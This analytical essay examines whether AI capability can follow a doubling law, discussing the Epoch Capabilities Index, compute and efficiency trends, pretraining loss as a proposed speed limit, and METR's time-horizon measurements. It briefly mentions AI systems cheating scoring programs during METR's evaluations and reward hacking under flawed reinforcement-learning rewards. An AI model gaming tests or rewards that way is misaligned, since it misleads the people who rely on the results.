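P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives about a 64 percent chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters. Elo ratings have no true zero, so a rating of 2,800 does not mean twice the skill of 1,400. But the formula 10^(S/400) converts a rating S into a Bradley–Terry strength, which does have a true zero, because a player of strength zero always loses. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, so the claim that the best chess program's strength doubles every year has a definite meaning. It means that the program's Elo rating rises by about 120 points a year.

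The same arithmetic works for a benchmark if we treat each question as an opponent. A system that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and one that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong. By this measure, a student who answers six of ten questions correctly is 2.25 times as strong as one who answers four, although the raw scores differ by a factor of 1.5. Lewis thinks it would be absurd to call either number the ratio of their abilities in maths.

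The doubling applies to odds, which depend partly on how precisely differences are measured. Lewis supposes that Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1 percent will nearly always hire Alice, so her odds of getting the job are very high. An employer who notices only differences of at least 50 percent will choose almost at random. Alice's productivity advantage is 10 percent in both cases. A benchmark that sharply separates similar systems raises the better system's odds in the same way.

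Speed has real multiples too, and some arguments about runaway AI rely on them. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) sets out one such argument. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems as able as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles. They then do two years' work in one year, the next two years' work in six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite if nothing intervened. This argument requires speed to double but does not establish anything about the intelligence of the faster researchers. It leads to an intelligence explosion only if thinking faster amounts to being more intelligent. Lewis notes that a developer can halve a model's response time by using more computing power to run it, and most people would not say that this made the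 model more intelligent.

Money also has a true zero. According to documents that Brock cites, OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Brock objects that economic value depends on what buyers want, so a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her fees. Lewis considers economic measures perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because people can see why they matter. A rule that AI companies' revenue doubles every year would be clear, but it would describe revenue rather than intelligence.

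### IQ and the Epoch Capabilities Index

IQ, the obvious candidate for a measure of general ability, gives a person's position in a group. Test designers convert people's ranks into positions on a bell curve, then set the average to 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 15. Both numbers are conventions. If the average were 0 and the standard deviation 1, scores of 115 and 130 would become 1 and 2, and the second score would be twice the first.

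Test designers also chose what counts as an equal step in IQ when they fitted scores to a bell curve. About 34 percent of people score between 85 and 100, and about 2 percent between 130 and 145. If designers had spaced people evenly by rank instead, the first interval would be about 16 times as wide as the second.

The psychologist Joel Michell made the general objection in a 1997 paper that Brock summarises. Amounts of a quantity such as length can be added, so two short rods laid end to end match a longer one, but two people with an IQ of 70 do not add up to one with an IQ of 140. Michell argued that researchers must establish that an attribute has this additive structure before they treat it as a quantity, and that psychologists had instead gone straight to building tests.

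Defenders of IQ can cite Charles Spearman's 1904 finding, recounted by Brock, that a child's results on different mental tests tended to be strong or weak together, which suggests that one general factor lies behind them. Lewis accepts that something similar holds for AI models, since those that lead on one benchmark tend to lead on others. This justifies ranking models on a single scale, but it doesn't establish how far apart they are.

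Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has turned that single line into a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Its purpose is to follow progress for longer than any one test allows, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out. The index combines 41 benchmarks by means of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, describes the method as stitching benchmarks together. Epoch's equation is

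score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b, also called the discrimination, describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The link function σ turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score, and Epoch uses the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With a slope of 1, a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, about 88 percent when it is two units above, and about 27 percent when it is one unit below.

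Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the published scores. Shared tests put these estimates on a single scale. If an old model has taken tests P and Q, and a new one has taken Q and R, then Q connects both models and all three tests.

The equation depends only on the gap between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by some number and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.7 on Epoch's original scale. Epoch now sets GPT-5 at 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Subtracting 110 from every score would put them at 40 and 20, and capability would seem to have doubled in 14 months.

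Epoch AI says that absolute values on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meaningless, so the ECI can't support a doubling rule. Epoch AI does claim that the ECI is an interval scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope should mean faster progress.

Whether two gains in benchmark score are equal steps in ability depends on the link function, the curve that converts ability into an expected score. Under a logistic curve, moving from 27 to 50 percent is a step of about one unit, and moving from 95 to 99 percent is about 1.65 units. Under a straight line that stops at 0 and 100, the second move is about a sixth as large as the first. Epoch's researchers found that a link of this straight-line kind fitted the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve, with each explaining about 87 percent of the variation, so the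 data do little to show which steps are equal.

Lewis expects the choice of link function to change the gaps between particular models but not the broad picture, and notes that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. If the shapes can differ, the scores determine only the order of the models.

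Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* presents item response theory as psychology's answer to its own measurement crisis, and as something AI evaluation could learn from. Item response theory separates the test taker's ability from the test's difficulty, which a raw percentage cannot do. But it assumes that ability is a quantity, so it does not answer Michell's objection.

The ECI's intervals have been compared with people's impressions once, and the two did not match. Many people found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But according to a passage Lewis quotes from the Rosetta Stone paper, the later jump was possibly twice as large under the fitted model. Epoch's researchers suggested that the many releases in between had dulled people's sense of the later jump, or that there was too little data on the early models. Either could be right.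 But if each unit of the index is supposed to represent an equal amount of impressiveness, this mismatch should count against the index.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Much of the interest in the ECI concerns changes in its slope, because some researchers expect AI systems to speed up AI research and want an early sign of it. Measuring changes in slope requires a scale with equal intervals, but not a true zero.

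Epoch AI first reported that in April 2024 growth in the best score accelerated by 90 percent, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its later analysis separated out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the result against three other measures. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted later data. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models generally predicted best. An index made from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, showed no acceleration.

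Lewis suggests that the change may come from the benchmarks. Around the time reasoning models appeared, test makers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If tests before 2024 mainly measured knowledge, later tests mainly measured reasoning, and the new models improved much faster at reasoning than at anything else, the index would show faster progress in general because it represents ability as a single quantity.

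Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. The ratio rises to about 2 when a step in Epoch's fitting that pulls the slopes toward a common value is left out. He also argues that the agreement between Epoch's measures is weaker than it looks. The mathematics index contains only one benchmark from before 2024, and that benchmark's slope is 30 to 40 percent lower than those of the others. He thinks the time horizon has a similar break between older, easier tasks and newer, harder ones. If so, three measures would have sped up together because they share a flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a break, did not speed up.

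Lewis calls this analysis "far from conclusive", and his reasons are sound. Slopes would be steeper if the benchmarks had changed the scale, but also if the newer tests separated models better and the equation corrected for it. The pattern could also come from the mix of models in the data. Most are recent, and they score close to zero or 100 percent on tests that are much too hard or too easy for them. Such tests would get shallow slopes whatever they measured, and many of the easy ones are old.

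The WeirdML results also have more than one possible explanation. Epoch notes that the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

A useful test would be to refit the index, scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. If the acceleration disappeared, Lewis's explanation would be much stronger. But fewer benchmarks give noisier estimates, and the noise alone could make the break vanish. Lewis gave this as his reason for not refitting the index on subsets of the benchmarks.

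The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, in line with Epoch's own caution. Progress sped up mainly on tests of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. Whether general capability also improved faster depends on how much weight reasoning deserves in it, and benchmark scores cannot settle that.

### Could intelligence become measurable?

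The history of temperature offers some hope for measuring intelligence. *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists built a temperature scale without already having one to check it against. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of liquids, but mercury and alcohol do not expand in proportion to each other, so thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for thermometers that at least agreed with others of their own type. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made with different kinds of glass, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

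Thermodynamic theory gave "twice as hot" a meaning. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through an ideal heat engine, whose efficiency does not depend on the substance inside it. The ratio of the hot side's temperature to the cold side's is the ratio of the heat the engine takes from the hot side to the heat it gives up to the cold side. If it takes in two units for every unit it gives up, the hot side is twice as hot, whatever liquid a thermometer uses.

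Lewis thinks that AI could follow this path, and in some ways more easily, because experimenters can reset an AI model between tests and it doesn't get tired. But he sees two large differences. Thermometers with different liquids gave scales of roughly the same shape, while AI measures don't. When the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress is a straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing point of water, which stay the same as instruments improve.

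Others have tried to begin with the theory. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition called universal intelligence in 2007, after collecting some seventy existing definitions. They pictured an agent, any system that acts and receives rewards, placed in every environment that a computer could simulate. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

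Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a true zero, the score of an agent that never earns any reward, so one agent's score can meaningfully be twice another's. But the measure's weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. An agent at 0.3 could double its score only once. An open-ended doubling rule is therefore false on this measure, which is the best-known definition of intelligence with a true zero.

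Researchers also cannot use the measure to rank real systems, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment, and the program's length depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of language makes the measure entirely subjective.

A more modest reply is that a measure of intelligence need only be a useful convention. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote of human testing in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, which he called a narrow definition but the only place to start. Similarly, a researcher can use the ECI to compare models without believing that it measures a natural quantity. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent AI capability, scores most of its hypotheses by differences in ECI. Its first two results kept the same sign under the Artificial Analysis index, which covers only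 55 percent of the papers. Their direction therefore probably does not depend on the details of either index, though the size of the effects may.

Lewis concedes part of this. People can often compare gaps as well as ranks. The United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger, although nobody has a unit of democracy. Likewise, true capability is surely closer to proportional to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the power of 250. But he denies that all conventions are equally good. Defining musicianship as how fast someone plays notes would be clear and easy to apply, but it would still be a bad definition.

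A convention also has to stay the same for everyone who relies on it. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's index using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Globaïa reported that METR used Anthropic's version in its November 2026 assessment of whether AI research at Anthropic was accelerating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie its scale to anything outside them, but that this makes the result harder to interpret.

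Epoch's own scores also change, because Epoch fits each new result jointly with all the other data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 153.99 in an earlier table and 153.06 in a later one, a difference of nearly a month's progress at 14 points a year. Epoch may also revise the values of 130 and 150 that anchor the scale. A forecast that the best ECI score will rise by 14 points a year until the end of 2027 can be proved wrong if the forecaster specifies which version of the index to use.

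## Doublings of computing power and efficiency

Doubling rules are much easier to state for AI's inputs than for intelligence, because operations, chips and money all have a true zero. Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. They count chips of different speeds in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match their computing power.

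### How fast computing power grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge after the release of ChatGPT, the quarterly additions grew about sixfold, doubling in less than five months.

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an Epoch estimate from earlier in 2026 that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubled about every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow about 380-fold in five years, compared with about 100-fold if it doubled every nine months. The two estimates differ at least partly because of their starting years, since the earlier one includes the surge of 2023 and the later one doesn't.

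Epoch also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin processors but had reported no Rubin sales by the end of July. This explanation can be tested, since growth should pick up once Nvidia reports those sales.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, by about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, so each doubling of compute has made a training run about 70 percent more expensive.

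| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

These rates can't all continue indefinitely. If training runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have been if it had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. GPT-5 instead used less pretraining compute than the model before it.

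It is also unclear which models the training rule covers. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If "frontier" means the most capable models, these smaller runs belong in the data and lower the trend. If it means the largest runs, they don't belong, but the trend is then less informative about the most capable models.

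### Doing the same with less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the other input that people describe with doubling rules. It rises when better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score. In an early estimate, published in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network that won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best methods needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of roughly five to 14 months.

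This way of measuring progress avoids much of the trouble with scales of intelligence because it tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score halves. It requires only a way to tell when two models have reached the same score.

Researchers combine the two kinds of growth in a single number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

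If a new method needs a third of the compute that an old one needed for the same result, the efficiency gain is 3, and a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. When training compute and efficiency both grow exponentially, their growth rates add. If training compute doubles every 5.2 months and the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, effective compute doubles about every 3.2 months. If the compute needed halves every 16 months instead, effective compute doubles about every 3.9 months.

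Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that current estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude across sources. He used simulations to test whether AI research done by AI could keep speeding up with no additional chips or people. It did in 49 percent of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove about 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

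One reason for the disagreement is that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware, has cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold gain, or about five halvings in roughly two years. But the gain applies to a run lasting minutes, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help more as runs get larger. In his hypothetical example, one method saves 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP and is four times as efficient at 10^25. A doubling time measured on small models may therefore be wrong for large ones.

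A comparison between developers doesn't by itself show how fast efficiency is improving. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times fewer operations. This is a gap between two developers at one date, and its size depends on how wasteful DeepSeek's training was. Converting it to a yearly rate would require knowing how long Magic took to build up the advantage.

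The choice of score matters even more for the cost of running a trained model. Epoch found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, the cost halved in nearly four months, and at the fastest, in a little over one month.

Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that the highest capability density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, a trend they call the densing law. A model's capability density is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) that a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

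Density has a true zero, so it can double. People often call it "capability per parameter", which is misleading because the calculation never measures an amount of capability. A model with twice the density does the same work as the reference at half the size. The result also depends on which reference models are chosen. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so part of the compute behind a dense model may have gone into another model.

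### From inputs to intelligence

The argument that intelligence doubles because its inputs do has three premises:

1. The compute used to train AI doubles every few months.
2. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every several months, so effective compute doubles faster still.
3. Intelligence rises in proportion to effective compute.

The growth of compute is well documented, and efficiency has clearly improved, although nobody knows exactly how fast. The argument depends on the premise that a model's capability grows in proportion to the compute and efficiency that go into it.

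The definition of effective compute can make this link look stronger than it is. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less pretraining compute, and a defender of the argument can attribute this to better methods. But if the defender infers the efficiency gain from GPT-5's performance, the model's effective compute is just that performance restated in FLOP, and more effective compute will go with more capability by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure efficiency separately, as the NanoGPT contest does by holding the task and hardware fixed. Even then, a steady rise in capability with compute would not establish that the two rise in proportion.

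Doubling efficiency also lets a developer run twice as many copies of a model, which is useful but may not be equivalent to having a better model. Many economic models of research treat more copies and better models as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the research output from a unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency alone does not increase that share. He also notes that the overall level of AI technology in his equations "has no natural units".

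The best evidence about what more compute does comes from scaling laws, which concern how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. It gives each possible token a probability. The loss for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 0.11 if it was 90 percent. The model's pretraining loss is its average loss over text it has not seen, and lower is better.

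As the online chapter *Scaling Laws* explains, loss falls smoothly with compute, in nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In symbols,

L(C) = k × C^(−b)

where C is compute, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues estimated b at about 0.05. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which brings it to 1.78. Another factor of ten brings it to 1.59, and a third to 1.42. Halving the original loss would take 2^20 times as much compute, about a million times. Training compute that grows fivefold a year needs more than eight years to grow that much.

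Intelligence may not be proportional to the fall in loss, because a small improvement in prediction could bring a large improvement in what a model can do. But the scaling law does not support strict proportionality between compute and intelligence, so that premise needs another basis.

Altman's February 2025 formula, in which intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, contradicts the premise. Each doubling of resources adds a fixed amount of intelligence, a, so a model at 10a gains 10 percent from the next doubling, and a model at 20a gains 5 percent. This is close to the scaling law over a modest range, since successive tenfold increases in the example cut the loss by similar amounts (0.22, 0.19 and 0.17). Altman did expect the economic value of intelligence to grow faster than exponentially as intelligence rose linearly.

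The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check of the logarithmic rule. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the rule predicts that scores will rise in a straight line over time. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year, which fits the rule at about six points per doubling of training compute. But non-reasoning models gained fewer than three points per doubling, under the same compute trend. A supporter of the rule could reply that reasoning models also use far more compute when answering, and Altman did count the resources used to run a model. Nobody can test that reply until someone adds up those resources.

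### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss as the main measure of AI progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he called it log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

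Pachocki published OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He argued that benchmarks saturate and have to be replaced, but that loss has remained informative through every generation. He wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could monitor their models well enough.

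Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. The main reason is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. It can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

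| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and between GPT-4o and o3 it missed almost all of a 22-point difference.

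Kaplan added that developers could game the measure once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to pursue scores instead of doing what people want. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, infers from the reply that developers held at a limit could also use the time to find better ways to train.

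Loss is also hard to compare between models that divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their average losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so there may have been some progress between them even though loss stayed flat. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with OpenAI's tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi recounts that Microsoft's AI chief suggested that comparisons between other developers might need to use loss per byte of text.

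Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's sample were 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.6, the same fall would remove two thirds. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but this assumption would let a defender of the trend interpret slower improvement in loss as rapid progress. To prevent that, someone would have to estimate the floor before the slowdown arrives.

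His forecast for the next stage is similarly hard to test. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### The break in 2026

The loss curve can still support a testable trend claim, whatever its relation to intelligence. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with a colleague at METR to fit two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

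A steady rise in compute would not produce this break, because under the scaling law each doubling of compute reduces loss by slightly less than the one before. Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though he said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the break may be largely a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The flat years and the steep ones would then be parts of the same delayed progress. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year on average, about twice the slow rate instead of seven times.

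The scaling law makes this explanation plausible. With b at 0.05, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 30 times as much effective compute. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases by that much in a little over two years, without any gain in efficiency. The calculation is rough because the estimate of b comes from older models and different text.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to argue that pretraining had not plateaued, and the figures do show that it was still improving in 2026. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. In late 2025 it would therefore have been correct to say that OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing, but wrong to conclude that it could not fall again.

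If a backlog caused the break, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. If AI is speeding up research, the pace should hold at about 0.156 a year or increase. Anthropic's data offer a partial check, since a similar break at a developer with no such backlog would count against gw's explanation. 机器之心 reported a large drop in loss for an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026, but one model is not enough to settle the question.

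## The time-horizon trend and how close it comes to a Moore's law

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, which makes it the leading candidate for a Moore's law of AI ability. Its unit is human working time, which everyone understands, but a single reading can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Developers can measure pretraining loss to several decimal places, but nobody can tell from a loss of 0.76 which jobs a model can do.

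The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* placed METR's chart in a line of exponential curves that began with Gordon Moore's. Moore's yearly doubling ended in the 1970s, though the article says it held up for more than 50 years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a trading program by writing code for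 a graphics processor, takes eight hours.

The researchers found most of these times by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On tasks of a minute or longer, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR counts only the successful ones. It combines their times with a geometric mean, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours instead of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies mainly on experts' estimates.

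METR then gives each AI system the same instructions, along with tools for writing and running code, and lets it attempt every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the system cheated the scoring program. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the probability that the system succeeds. The number α describes how able the system is, and β describes how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50 percent, which happens at log₂ t = α/β. That t is the system's 50 percent time horizon, which METR plots against the system's release date.

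In December 2025, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's odds of success are therefore even at the longer length and 4 to 1 at the shorter one. The two lengths are 3.4 doublings apart, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds by about a third. At that rate, Opus 4.5 has about a 71 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 33 percent chance of completing a 16-hour task.

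The curve is so shallow that a modest change in results moves the crossing point a long way. If the odds of success had been a third lower on every task, the horizon would have been half as long.

A system with a 50 percent success rate at a given task length may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR reports on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

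According to the page, a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not, as is often assumed, how long a system works on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours, because the human testers had no prior knowledge of the project. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer instead.

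### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart explained 98 percent of the variation. They said the trend might have sped up in 2024.

A straight line can fit many doublings very well and still be wrong about the last few, as with Koomey's law of energy efficiency.

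In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set to 228, raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and gave new horizon estimates for 14 of the 33 models METR had measured (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old error ranges. The doubling time over 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, close to the original figure, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

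| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models from 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

People have started to confuse these doubling times, much as they came to attribute David House's 18-month figure to Moore. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes a four-month doubling to METR's original plot. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for recent models.

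The speed-up refutes the claim that the time horizon has a constant doubling time of seven months. In the nine months after the first paper, horizons rose about sixfold, according to METR's published list of the method's limits. That is a doubling about every three and a half months. Doubling every seven months would have produced a rise of about 2.4-fold.

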